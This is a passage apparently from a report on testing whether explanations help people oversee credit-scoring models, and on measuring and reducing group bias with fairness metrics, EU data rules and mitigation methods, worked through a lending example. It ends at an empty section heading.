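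Every group in the trial got an explanation, so the trial can't show whether an explanation is better than none. The algorithm was also much simpler than a real lender's. Still, over 90 percent of people in every group spotted the false record, which they could check against the applicant's profile. A refusal letter that shows the data used and where it came from gives applicants a good chance of finding such mistakes, but it is unrealistic to expect them to find flaws in the model's logic as well.

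Applicants may also want to know what to change. The review of medical imaging studies describes an experiment in which 118 participants without medical expertise rated counterfactual explanations above LIME and one other method for understanding, trust and satisfaction. Those ratings do not show whether people could act on the explanations. A lender can test this by asking people who read an explanation what they would change, then running the model on the changed application.

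### Auditors and developers

Few experiments have directly tested whether explanations help auditors or developers. Unlike a loan officer, they can run the model thousands of times and compare groups of applicants. But the survey by Krishna and colleagues showed that explanations can confuse them too.

A misleading explanation can also hide a defect. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times more when its explanations concealed the bias than when they revealed it.

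A lender could test whether explanations help its auditors by giving them 12 copies of its model, six of them with a planted defect such as a proxy for ethnicity or an income column in the wrong currency. All the auditors would get the usual error rates by group, and half would also get explanations. The lender would compare how many defects each half found, how long they took, and how often they reported a defect in a sound model.

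### Designs that make people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a design that interrupts people before they can accept advice automatically. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three of them with a simulated AI that was right 75 percent of the time. Participants looked at a photo of a meal and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to see it. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

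When the AI was wrong, people who saw everything immediately picked the right ingredient 8 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent of the time for people using the forcing designs and 49 percent for people with no AI. Over all the meals, people with either kind of AI help chose correctly 56 to 57 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for people working alone. The forcing designs therefore helped participants catch more errors without lowering overall performance, although they still followed the wrong suggestion 48 percent of the time.

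Another approach is to drop the recommendation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes evaluative AI, which presents evidence for and against each option and leaves the choice to the person. Benk and Miller tested a related design with 290 people, who judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time, while others got no recommendation but could explore the evidence and its uncertainty.

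Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who got recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence than people without AI, and the shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who explored the evidence required about as much of it as those without AI. Knowing more about the task did not prevent the shift. Requiring less evidence isn't always worse, since these participants were cautious to begin with, but in a fraud investigation it would lead to more false accusations.

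Source material may be more useful than an explanation of it. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI system's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. They could open the documents behind the verdict, and they named these as the most useful information whether or not the AI was right. For a loan officer, the equivalent would be a link from each reason the system gives to the bank statement or credit record behind it.

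These designs make decisions slower. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people spent 28.9 seconds per decision with only a recommendation and 48.5 seconds when they explored the evidence, an increase of 68 percent. The same increase in a ten-minute review of each of the lender's 2,490 refusals would add about 280 hours of work.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that users often found the most effective forcing designs frustrating or cumbersome. In the meal experiment, participants rated the forcing designs as slightly more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64), but their trust and willingness to use the system did not fall significantly.

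Forcing designs do not always work. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy demanding thinking. Asking people for their own judgement first may make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions made doctors more accurate if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but barely helped afterwards. A lender should therefore try a forcing design on its own staff before requiring it.

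### Why satisfaction ratings mislead

It is easy to ask users whether an explanation was helpful, but their answers are a poor predictor of how well they will decide. In one of Buçinca and colleagues' experiments, people judged the fat content of meals with help from a simulated AI. They recognised its errors better when it showed them similar meals, yet they preferred and trusted explanations that listed the ingredients. When the researchers instead asked people to predict the AI's answer, a common way to test explanations, people preferred to see similar meals.

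Other experiments found similar mismatches. In *To Trust or to Think*, people who trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. Participants in the FCA trial felt more confident with the explanations that made their judgement worse. The radiologists in Spitzer's study rated the three formats as similarly helpful, although they were more accurate with some than with others. An explanation can feel satisfying because it removes doubt, but an overseer needs some doubt to catch errors.

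Ratings should not count towards the pass mark, but they are still worth collecting because staff may look for ways around a screen they dislike.

### A test the lender could run

An article in The Parliament Magazine proposed that the AI Act require randomised trials of whether people can use good advice and reject bad advice. The Act does not require such trials, but a lender can run a small one.

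Suppose the lender has 40 loan officers. Each judges 40 files of past borrowers whose outcomes are known, rescored by the current model. Ten of the 40 scores lead to a wrong decision. This 25 percent error rate is higher than the model's real rate of 15.5 percent, but it provides enough errors to measure. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medical decisions, used the same rate because more errors might have made participants distrust the system. Officers may be more alert in the test than at work, so the results will probably be somewhat optimistic.

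Each officer sees 20 files with the score alone and 20 with the score and an explanation, and each set of 20 contains five errors. Half of the officers see a given file with an explanation and the other half see it without one, so differences in file difficulty or officer skill don't favour either version. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used a similar design in which each intensive-care doctor worked under all four conditions with different patients.

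The lender could set these pass marks:

- Officers correct at least 10 percentage points more of the errors with the explanation than without it.
- The share of right outputs they overturn rises by no more than 3 points.
- With the explanation, they also meet the marks already set for Article 14, correcting at least 60 percent of errors and overturning at most 10 percent of right outputs.

Each version produces 200 decisions on files with errors (40 officers × 5 files). If officers catch about half of the errors, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25/200 + 0.25/200) = 0.05, or 5 points. An explanation that had no effect would reach the 10-point mark about 2 percent of the time, and one that raised the catch rate by 14 points would reach it about 80 percent of the time. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) used the same 80 percent probability of detecting a real effect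 to plan its trial.

A third version could show whether officers read the explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes giving clinicians explanations with the inputs and their contributions shuffled, without telling them. If shuffled explanations work as well as real ones, the officers are probably responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

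The lender could also show officers the file, then the score, then the explanation, and record their decision at each stage. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used this method to separate the effect of a prediction from that of its explanation. However, deciding before seeing the score pushes officers to think through the case themselves, so the results may not apply to officers who normally see everything at once.

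The lender should test the refusal letter separately with people who resemble its applicants. It could randomly assign 800 people to the current letter or a new one and give each person two cases, one with a false record and one without. At least 90 percent of those who get the new letter should find the false record, a level that every group in the FCA trial reached. The lender should also count how many people challenge the correct decision and how many can name a change that would get the loan approved.

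## Measuring bias

An accurate refusal letter can't show whether the lender refuses one group too often. To find out, the team chooses the groups to compare, identifies who belongs to them, picks a measure and calculates it with a margin of error. It also has to check the recorded outcomes, since bias in them can make an unfair system look fair.

### Choosing the groups

The EU's non-discrimination directives provide a first list of characteristics to check for bias: age, disability, gender, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation (van Bekkum, 2025, *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*). Other characteristics can matter too. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tested a way of auditing medical risk models on simulated patients, and included insurance, income and housing because an audit limited to race and sex would miss gaps linked to those factors.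 In Amsterdam, full-time parents were among the people Smart Check wrongly flagged most often.

Comparing one characteristic at a time can hide a gap between subgroups. Suppose a lender approves 90 percent of men and 70 percent of women in group A, and 70 percent of men and 90 percent of women in group B. If all four subgroups are the same size, the lender approves 80 percent of men, of women, of group A and of group B. Comparing men with women, or group A with group B, therefore shows no gap, although the approval rate for women in group A and men in group B is 20 percentage points lower than for the other two subgroups.

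Combining two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands gives 40 subgroups. If the team tests each one for a gap at the usual 5 percent level, it has about an 87 percent chance of at least one false alarm even when no gap exists (1 − 0.95^40, if the tests are independent). The team should name its main comparisons in advance and correct for the number of tests.

### When the law allows sensitive data

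A team can't measure ethnic bias without some information about ethnicity. Van Bekkum gives an example, based on a real Dutch audit, of an agency that looks for student grant fraud using students' type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. Ethnicity isn't one of these inputs, but they may act as proxies for it. To find out whether they do, the agency has to compare them with data on ethnicity.

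The GDPR generally prohibits the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so a lender can often measure those gaps with data it already holds. For the rest, Article 4a of the AI Act now provides an exception. The provider of a high-risk system may use special categories where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct the biases covered by Article 10, under six conditions:

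- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits reuse of the data by technical means and protects it with up-to-date security, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
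- The provider's records explain why it needed the data and why other data were not enough.

The earlier rule covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends the permission to their deployers, and to providers and deployers of other AI, if the possible biases are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A bank can therefore test a model it has bought, though the extension does not require anyone to test.

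The European Commission's draft would have replaced "strictly necessary" with "necessary". The EU's data protection authorities objected in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, and the final text keeps the stricter wording. Article 4a already applies, although the duties in Article 10 begin later. According to the amendment's preamble, providers need the data now to prepare for those duties.

Van Bekkum, writing about the same wording in the earlier rule, argues that strict necessity requires a team to specify exactly which bias it is looking for and to use the least intrusive method. A sample of the dataset will often be enough. The organisation also needs an ordinary legal basis under the GDPR, and van Bekkum considers the provider's legal duty to examine its data the most plausible one. A bank that only deploys the model will find this harder to argue, because Article 4a imposes no duty on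 it.

### Asking, inferring and using a third party

The most direct way to collect data on characteristics such as ethnicity is to ask people. Some will decline, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Van Bekkum adds that experts disagree about whether ethnicity should be self-reported or determined by fixed criteria, so two careful surveys could classify the same applicants differently.

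A team can instead infer membership, for instance from surnames and postcodes. Mistakes in this step usually make a real gap look smaller. Suppose a method correctly identifies 85 percent of group A and 80 percent of group B in the lending example, and its mistakes have nothing to do with who gets a loan. The results for applicants who would repay are:

| | True groups | Inferred groups |
|---|---:|---:|
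| True positive rate, group A | 90.0% | 89.5% |
| True positive rate, group B | 80.0% | 84.6% |
| Difference | 10.0 points | 4.9 points |

The model would now meet the 5-point limit that the lender and its supplier agreed, but only because the method put some people in the wrong group. If the mistakes do depend on who gets a loan, the measured gap could be too large instead. For example, a method based on postcodes might recognise members of group B mainly in poor neighbourhoods, where more people are refused credit. Checking the method's accuracy requires a sample of people whose actual group the team knows, so inference reduces the need for sensitive data but does not remove it.

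Another option is a trusted third party, such as a national statistics office that already holds ethnicity data. The lender could send it the decisions and get back only a table of counts for each group. Van Bekkum thinks a provider may receive anonymised data in this way, but the condition that no other party may access the data rules out a general data-sharing platform. The counts still contain errors, because they leave out people whose records the office can't match, who may be recent arrivals with short credit histories. Published averages by postcode are a poor substitute, because they describe everyone in an area rather than the applicants.

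### Four measures applied to the lending example

The measures below compare different parts of the same table of decisions.

The **selection-rate ratio** is the lower group selection rate divided by the higher one. Under the "four-fifths rule" from US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact (*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, 2026).

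**Equal true positive rates** mean that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of approval in each group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls this equal opportunity.

**Equalised odds** is stricter because it requires groups to have equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates, so people who would default also have the same chance of approval in each group.

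**Predictive parity** requires the same share of approved applicants to repay in each group. This share is called the predictive value.

| | Group A | Group B | Comparison |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base rate (applicants who would repay) | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Selection rate | 78% | 63.5% | ratio 0.81 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| False positive rate | 30% | 25% | 5 points |
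| Predictive value | 92.3% | 88.2% | 4.1 points |

The lender narrowly passes the four-fifths rule, but that result depends on comparing approval rates rather than refusal rates. The lender refuses 36.5 percent of applicants in group B and 22 percent in the other group, so members of group B are 1.66 times as likely to be turned down.

The other rows support opposite complaints. The lender refuses creditworthy members of group B twice as often as those of group A, which group B can object to. But 11.8 percent of group B's approved borrowers default, compared with 7.7 percent of group A's, so group A can object that the lender seems more lenient towards group B.

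### Why the measures cannot all be equal

The conflict follows from arithmetic. Take a group of N applicants with base rate p. Write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, and PV for the predictive value. The lender approves N × p × TPR people who repay and N × (1 − p) × FPR people who default. Among those approved, the number of defaulters for each repayer is (1 − PV) / PV, so:

[N × (1 − p) × FPR] / [N × p × TPR] = (1 − PV) / PV

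Rearranging gives:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PV) / PV] × TPR

For group A, this is 4 × 0.083 × 0.90 = 0.30, as in the table. For group B, it is 2.33 × 0.134 × 0.80 = 0.25.

Suppose the lender gives both groups a true positive rate of 90 percent and a predictive value of 92.3 percent. The last two factors are then the same for both groups, but p / (1 − p) is still 4 for group A and 2.33 for group B, so the false positive rate must be 30 percent for group A and 17.5 percent for group B. A lender that approves some repayers and some defaulters in each group can make all three measures equal only when the base rates are equal.

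It could choose equalised odds instead, with rates of 90 and 30 percent in both groups. It would then approve 1,260 repayers and 180 defaulters in group B. The predictive value there would be 87.5 percent, still below group A's 92.3 percent. The selection rates would also differ, at 78 and 72 percent. That difference is always:

(base rate A − base rate B) × (TPR − FPR) = 0.10 × 0.60 = 6 points

A lender's model satisfies equalized odds if it approves repayers at the same rate in every group, and defaulters at the same rate in every group. If two groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of applicants who would repay, such a model will approve the groups at different rates unless it approves defaulters as readily as repayers, which would make it useless. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) recommends estimating the base rates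 before interpreting a gap in selection rates, since the gap may partly reflect them.

This arithmetic explains a dispute about COMPAS, a tool US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica reported in 2016 that the tool made more harmful errors about Black defendants. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) reports that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants low-risk.

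Northpointe, the developer, replied that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending in both groups, and Chouldechova found this approximately true. The recorded reoffending rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. Putting all these figures into the identity gives similar predictive values for a high-risk rating, about 62 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants. Because the reoffending rates differed so much, a tool with equal predictive values had to have unequal error rates.

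Chouldechova recognised that the error rates could cause harm. If a high-risk rating leads to a harsher penalty, some people who would not have reoffended receive that penalty, and more of them are Black. The gap in error rates also persisted among people charged with minor offences who had few prior offences.

Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that when base rates differ between groups, a useful but imperfect score can meet at most one of three conditions: the same distribution of scores in each group, the same distribution in each group among people with the same outcome, and the same meaning for each score in every group. They also prove that passing any finite list of fairness tests can't certify a model as fair, because as long as the groups' data differ, some further comparison will be unequal. They count every such difference as a violation, including differences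 that nobody would object to, so this second result doesn't show that every model treats people badly. It is still a good reason not to treat a passed checklist as proof of fairness.

### Who favours which measure, and why

Selection rates appeal to regulators because they are simple and require no data on outcomes. They are also useful when outcome data is unreliable. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could equalise them by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other. Requiring equal selection rates would also rule out a perfectly accurate model whenever base rates differ between groups.

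Hardt and colleagues prefer measures that take the outcome into account, such as equal opportunity and equalised odds. A perfect model satisfies both, so a lender can improve its result by collecting better information about the group it judges less accurately. In their view, this moves the burden of poor predictions from the disadvantaged group to the organisation making the decisions.

People who use a score directly tend to want it to mean the same thing for everyone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who applies one threshold to all patients and could not use the score if its meaning varied between them. For detention decisions, the same work favours equal rates of wrongful detention across groups, because each error locks up a person who would not have offended.

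The right measure of bias can differ even within a hospital. For a system that decides who gets extra support after discharge, Roy and colleagues prioritize equal rates of missed cases, because a missed patient goes home without help while a false alarm mainly wastes staff time. For sepsis alerts, they also compare rates of missed cases, but at a fixed alarm rate. Sepsis can kill within hours, but too many false alarms lead staff to ignore real ones.

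The AI Act does not specify a fairness measure, as Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*. ISO/IEC's international technical report *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) covers several, including equalised odds, equality of opportunity and equal selection rates. The abstract of the draft European standard prEN 18283, CEN/CENELEC's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, refers to bias that providers and deployers do not want "according to their specification", which suggests that they will still have to make some choices themselves.

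Equal true positive rates are a sensible main test for the lender, because the applicants with the strongest complaint are those who were refused but would have repaid. The lender should still publish the other rows, because the main test would not detect a rise in false positives, which would leave more people with debts they can't repay.

Hardt and colleagues show that situations with different causes can produce identical statistics, so none of these measures can explain why a gap exists. The model may be using a proxy for ethnicity, or its inputs may predict repayment less well for group B. To tell these apart, the team has to examine the inputs and how the lender collected them.

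### How small groups blur the result

A true positive rate calculated from a sample has a margin of error of about:

1.96 × √[TPR × (1 − TPR) / number of repayers]

This range would contain the real rate in roughly 95 of 100 samples. The margin depends on the number of repayers, not the size of the whole group. With group B's 1,400 repayers and a rate of 80 percent, the margin is 2.1 points. With only 50 repayers, it is 11.1 points, so the real rate could plausibly be from 69 to 91 percent.

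The 10-point gap between the groups also has a margin of error. With all 10,000 applicants, the gap lies between about 7.8 and 12.2 points, clearly above the 5-point limit. If the sample contained only 50 repayers from group B and 229 from group A, the range would be −1.7 to 21.7 points, and the lender could not tell whether it had passed, failed badly or even favoured group B.

The four-fifths result is uncertain, even with 10,000 applicants. If they are treated as a sample of future applicants, the uncertainty range around the ratio of 0.81 is about 0.79 to 0.84, which includes the 0.80 limit.

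These formulas become unreliable for very small groups. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, use them for selection rates only when the group and everyone else each include at least 30 approvals and 30 refusals. Otherwise, they simulate which rates would be compatible with the data. They also calculate how large a group must be for a disadvantage to be statistically significant. If a system rejects 90 percent of all applicants, as a recruitment filter might, the group needs at least 35 members, even if all of them are rejected.

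A test that finds no significant gap is weak evidence of fairness when the group is small. In *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test detected a planted 15-point gap in about 9 percent of runs when the subgroup had 5 members and in about 95 percent when it had 120. The paper recommends labeling such small subgroups "unresolved", then collecting more data, combining related groups or examining how the system makes its decisions.

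Real audits come close to these limits. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares true positive rates between racial groups in a diabetes dataset where two groups had only 43 and 31 hospital stays followed by readmission. The 31 stays came from 24 patients. Repeat stays by one patient tend to resemble each other, so a formula that treats each stay as a separate patient gives too narrow a margin of error.

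The same work reran models under different numerical settings, which can slightly change their outputs. Of the 17 pass-or-fail results whose margin of error included the limit, 6 changed, while none of the other 43 did. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the results, but it supports reporting a result as "unresolved" when its margin of error includes the limit.

A team can also use the margin to decide how much sensitive data it needs. To estimate group B's true positive rate to within 5 points, the lender needs about 246 repayers from the group, or about 350 members if 70 percent repay. It would struggle to show that collecting the ethnicity of all 10,000 applicants was strictly necessary for that purpose.

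### When the recorded outcome is biased

All the measures except the selection rate treat the recorded outcome as the truth. A 2019 study in *Science* by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a case where it wasn't, a widely used US algorithm that helped health systems identify patients with high health needs. Roy and colleagues recount that the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients because it used the cost of care as a stand-in for need. The overall accuracy figures did not reveal the problem.

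Cost partly reflects medical need, since sicker people generally need more care, but it also depends on how easily people can get that care. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one costs $10,000 a year and the other costs $6,000 because they have trouble reaching a doctor. A model that predicts cost perfectly will rank the second patient lower. If every test also uses cost as the outcome, the model will have a true positive rate of 100 percent and a false positive rate of zero in every group. It will therefore satisfy equalised odds and predictive parity even though it directs help away from people who need it.

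Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing patients' scores with their health. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Other teams can do the same by choosing a second outcome that doesn't share the weakness of the one the score predicts, and checking whether people with equal scores fare equally on it.

Measuring instruments can be biased too. Roy and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which devices that estimate blood oxygen through the skin missed dangerously low levels about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. If a hospital used those readings as the outcome in an audit, the audit would contain the same error.

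Past human decisions, such as the investigations that Smart Check learned from, create a similar problem. A lender's default records may also reflect how staff treated customers. If staff offered payment holidays more readily to group A, fewer of those customers would appear as defaulters, and the base rates of 80 and 70 percent would partly reflect that difference in treatment.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

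Because refused applicants get no loan to repay, a real lender would see only part of the lending example's table:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Approved and repaid | 5,760 | 1,120 |
| Approved and defaulted | 480 | 150 |
| Refused, outcome unknown | 1,760 | 730 |

The lender can still calculate selection rates and predictive values. It can't calculate true or false positive rates, because both require the number of refused people who would have repaid. Group B's true positive rate could be anywhere from 60.5 percent, if all 730 refused applicants would have repaid, to 100 percent, if none would have. Group A's could be anywhere from 76.6 to 100 percent. These ranges overlap so much that the lender can't tell from the approved loans alone which group it treats worse.

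A test on past borrowers shows how a new model treats creditworthy people whom the old system approved, but not how it treats those whom the old system wrongly refused.

A lender can get direct evidence of whether refused applicants would repay by approving a few of them at random. If it approved one in 20 of the 2,490 refused applicants, it would make about 125 extra loans, and about 79 of those borrowers would default. Only about 37 of the loans would go to group B, so the estimated range for that group's true positive rate would still be wide, at about 74 to 87 percent, though much narrower than before. The lender would also have to justify lending to people when it expected many of them to be unable to repay.

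To find out whether refused applicants would have repaid, a lender can check whether they repaid similar loans from other lenders. This costs less than lending to some of them as a test, but applicants who got a loan elsewhere may be better risks than those whom everyone refused. A statistical model can also estimate the missing repayment outcomes from approved applicants with similar data, assuming that both groups repay at similar rates. The lender should report how much the measured gap between demographic groups changes under less favourable assumptions.

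Employers face the same difficulty, because they never see how rejected candidates would have performed.

### Language models in hiring and care

Testing a model with pairs of applications that differ only in a protected attribute, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with language models, avoids some of these problems. The test material includes the attribute, so nobody needs to collect real applicants' ethnicity or know how they would have performed.

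Suppose an employer tests a language model on 1,000 pairs of invented applications, with the two versions in each pair differing in only one attribute. The model advances only the first version in 70 pairs and only the second in 33. The difference in advancement rates is (70 − 33) / 1,000, or 3.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2 points. The decisions differed in 103 pairs, but the average difference is smaller because the two directions partly cancel out. Some of those 103 differences may be random, since a language model can give different answers to the same question. The employer should also run identical copies of applications through the model and count how often the decision changes.

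A paired test can miss proxies. It changes an applicant's name or stated religion but leaves their schools, address and career gaps the same, and the model may penalise a group through those details. The employer should therefore also compare groups' selection rates among real applicants.

Real hiring data can mislead as well. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* describes work by Sariola and colleagues (2026) on hiring data resampled to equalise the groups' base rates. The usual measures then suggested parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10 percent. In audit studies, researchers typically send employers matched applications, so the results don't depend on an employer's own record of who deserved a job.

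In health care, a model that gives different answers for different groups of patients isn't always biased. A language model that helps to prioritise patients may be right to give the same abdominal pain a different priority in a woman who could be pregnant. Clinicians should therefore decide the correct priority for both versions of each case before the test, and the team should compare how often the model misses an urgent case in each group.

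## Reducing bias and counting the cost

The lending model rejects 20 percent of creditworthy applicants in group B and 10 percent in group A. This 10-point gap is twice what the lender and its supplier agreed to allow. They can correct the training data, change how they train the model, or adjust the threshold that turns its scores into decisions. Any of these changes will alter who gets a loan, so the team has to record who gains and who loses as well as how far the gap closes.

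### Correcting the data

The team should first check whether the data are wrong. If the default records partly reflect how staff treated customers, as in the payment-holiday example, the lender should correct the records before changing the model. If the model predicts poorly for group B because many of its members have short credit histories, another source of data, such as rent payments, may help. Such repairs can both reduce the gap and improve accuracy.

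*Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, an article from the Dutch statistics office CBS, describes a 2020 comparison of fairness methods at the City of Amsterdam. The researcher concluded that how much predictive power is lost by using these methods depends mainly on the quality of the original dataset. The international specification on this subject, ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), also covers data sources, labelling and buying systems from others.

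Another option is reweighing, the kind of correction Amsterdam made to its training data. Kamiran and Calders, the computer scientists who developed it, give each record a weight in training that depends on its group s and its outcome y:

weight = P(s) × P(y) / P(s and y)

The top of the fraction is how common the combination would be if group and outcome were unrelated, and the bottom is how common it is in the data. For the lending example, the weights are:

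| | Actual share of records | Share if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Group A, repaid | 64% | 62.4% | 0.98 |
| Group A, defaulted | 16% | 17.6% | 1.10 |
| Group B, repaid | 14% | 15.6% | 1.11 |
| Group B, defaulted | 6% | 4.4% | 0.73 |

With these weights, 78 percent of each group repays, so inputs that only indicate which group someone belongs to are less useful in training. This helps if the recorded difference between the groups is an error. If group B really defaults more often, the weights make the data less accurate, and the model may approve more people who can't repay. Reweighing also doesn't directly equalize true positive rates, so the team has to retrain the model and measure the gap again.

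### Adding a constraint to training

The team can instead build the fairness requirement into training. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) turns the requirement into a series of ordinary training runs in which some errors cost more than others. For the lender, each run would minimise:

share of wrong decisions + λ × (true positive rate of A − true positive rate of B)

The number λ sets how much weight training gives to the gap relative to errors. With λ = 0.05, refusing a repayer in group B counts as about 1.36 errors, and refusing one in group A counts as about 0.92. The software trains a model with these weights, measures the gap, and raises λ if the gap is still too large. It works with any model whose training procedure accepts weighted records.

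The result is usually a mixture of several models, and the software picks one at random for each decision. Two identical applicants could therefore get different answers, which would be hard to justify in a refusal letter. A variant that tries a range of values for λ and keeps one model avoids this. The mixture also takes longer to train. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) found that it took about ten times as long as the boosted trees it was built on.

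### Setting a different threshold for each group

The simplest correction is to lower the threshold for group B, without changing the model, until the lender approves 90 percent of the group's repayers, the same share as in group A. Suppose the lender then approves 140 more repayers and 90 more defaulters. The profit figures in the table are based on a gain of 1 for each repaid loan and a loss of 5 for each default.

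| | Same threshold | Lower threshold for B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Approved repayers in group B | 1,120 | 1,260 |
| Approved defaulters in group B | 150 | 240 |
| True positive rate, A and B | 90% and 80% | 90% and 90% |
| False positive rate, A and B | 30% and 25% | 30% and 40% |
| Predictive value, A and B | 92.3% and 88.2% | 92.3% and 84.0% |
| Accuracy | 84.5% | 85.0% |
| Profit | 3,730 | 3,420 |

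Accuracy rises because 61 percent of the 230 newly approved people repay. Profit falls by 310, or 8 percent, because it takes five repaid loans to make up for one default. At that ratio, a loan is worth making only if the applicant's chance of repaying is above five in six. The change would increase profit if a default lost less than about 1.56 times what a repaid loan earns (140 / 90).

The correction does not reduce accuracy, but it substantially reduces the lender's profit, and the 90 people who default may also be worse off than if the lender had refused them. The gaps in the other two measures grow, as expected when base rates are unequal.

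Cruz and Hardt tested whether more elaborate methods do better than separate group thresholds. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets of 49,000 to 2.3 million records each, five of them from a US census survey. Earlier comparisons had often given the competing methods different underlying models, or compared methods that had reduced the gap between groups to different degrees. Cruz and Hardt therefore reset the thresholds of every model to make it as accurate as possible, picked the most accurate one, and applied separate group thresholds to that model alone. At each level of equalised odds, it matched or beat the accuracy of every other model they had trained.

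This is good evidence that a team should build the most accurate score it can before correcting it for bias. The evidence is limited to tabular data and equalised odds, and Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text.

### Why separate thresholds may be unlawful

With two thresholds, the lender would refuse someone in group A whose score falls between them and approve someone in group B with the same score. Because the only relevant difference between these two people is a protected attribute, this is likely to be illegal disparate treatment in US lending. In employment, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly forbids different cut-off scores on job tests based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

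In EU law, setting a separate threshold for each group looks like direct discrimination, which is harder to justify than a neutral rule with unequal effects. The law makes an exception for "positive action" that compensates for a group's disadvantages, but the Court of Justice has rejected hiring rules that gave one group automatic and unconditional priority. A lender would need legal advice before relying on the exception.

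Data protection is another obstacle. To apply the right threshold, the lender would have to know the ethnicity of every applicant for as long as it used the system. That is hard to reconcile with the deletion rule in Article 4a of the AI Act.

Better data, reweighing and training constraints carry less legal risk if the model doesn't take the protected attribute as an input and everyone faces the same threshold. The team then needs the attribute only for the records it uses in development. A refused applicant in group A could still argue that the developers designed the model around group membership. But a lender may have good reason to choose one of these methods even though separate thresholds did best in Cruz and Hardt's tests.

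### Searching for a less discriminatory model

The team can also look for another model that does the same job with a smaller gap. US disparate impact law gives employers a reason to do so, because an employer that shows a selection practice is necessary can still lose the case if it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice that does less harm to the protected group. Regulation B no longer creates such liability for lenders, but the Fair Housing Act still can. EU law similarly requires a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group to be an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim.

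Such alternatives exist because, as Rudin argued, many models fit noisy outcomes like repayment almost equally well. These models make mistakes about different people. Suppose a second lending model approves 89 percent of group A's repayers and 85 percent of group B's. If it also approves 636 defaulters, compared with the first model's 630, both models make 8,450 correct decisions. The second model's gap between the groups is 4 points, which is within the agreed limit, and its profit is 3,706, which is 24 lower than the first model's.

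To find such a model, the team trains a few hundred candidates with different inputs, settings and random starting points. It discards those that fall below a minimum accuracy set in advance, then chooses the remaining model with the smallest gap. Cruz and Hardt point to earlier work in which changing an algorithm's settings alone produced a wide range of fairness results. In image recognition, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that carefully selected models from ordinary training did about as well as specialised fairness methods, and sometimes better.

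When a team compares many models, the smallest measured gap may be due to luck. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 10 points, and the team tests them on 1,000 applicants, of whom 140 are repayers from group B. If the measurement errors were independent, the best model would show a gap of only about 1 point. The errors are correlated when the team tests all the models on the same applicants, so the effect is usually smaller, but the team should still measure the chosen model again on new data.

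### What large comparisons have found

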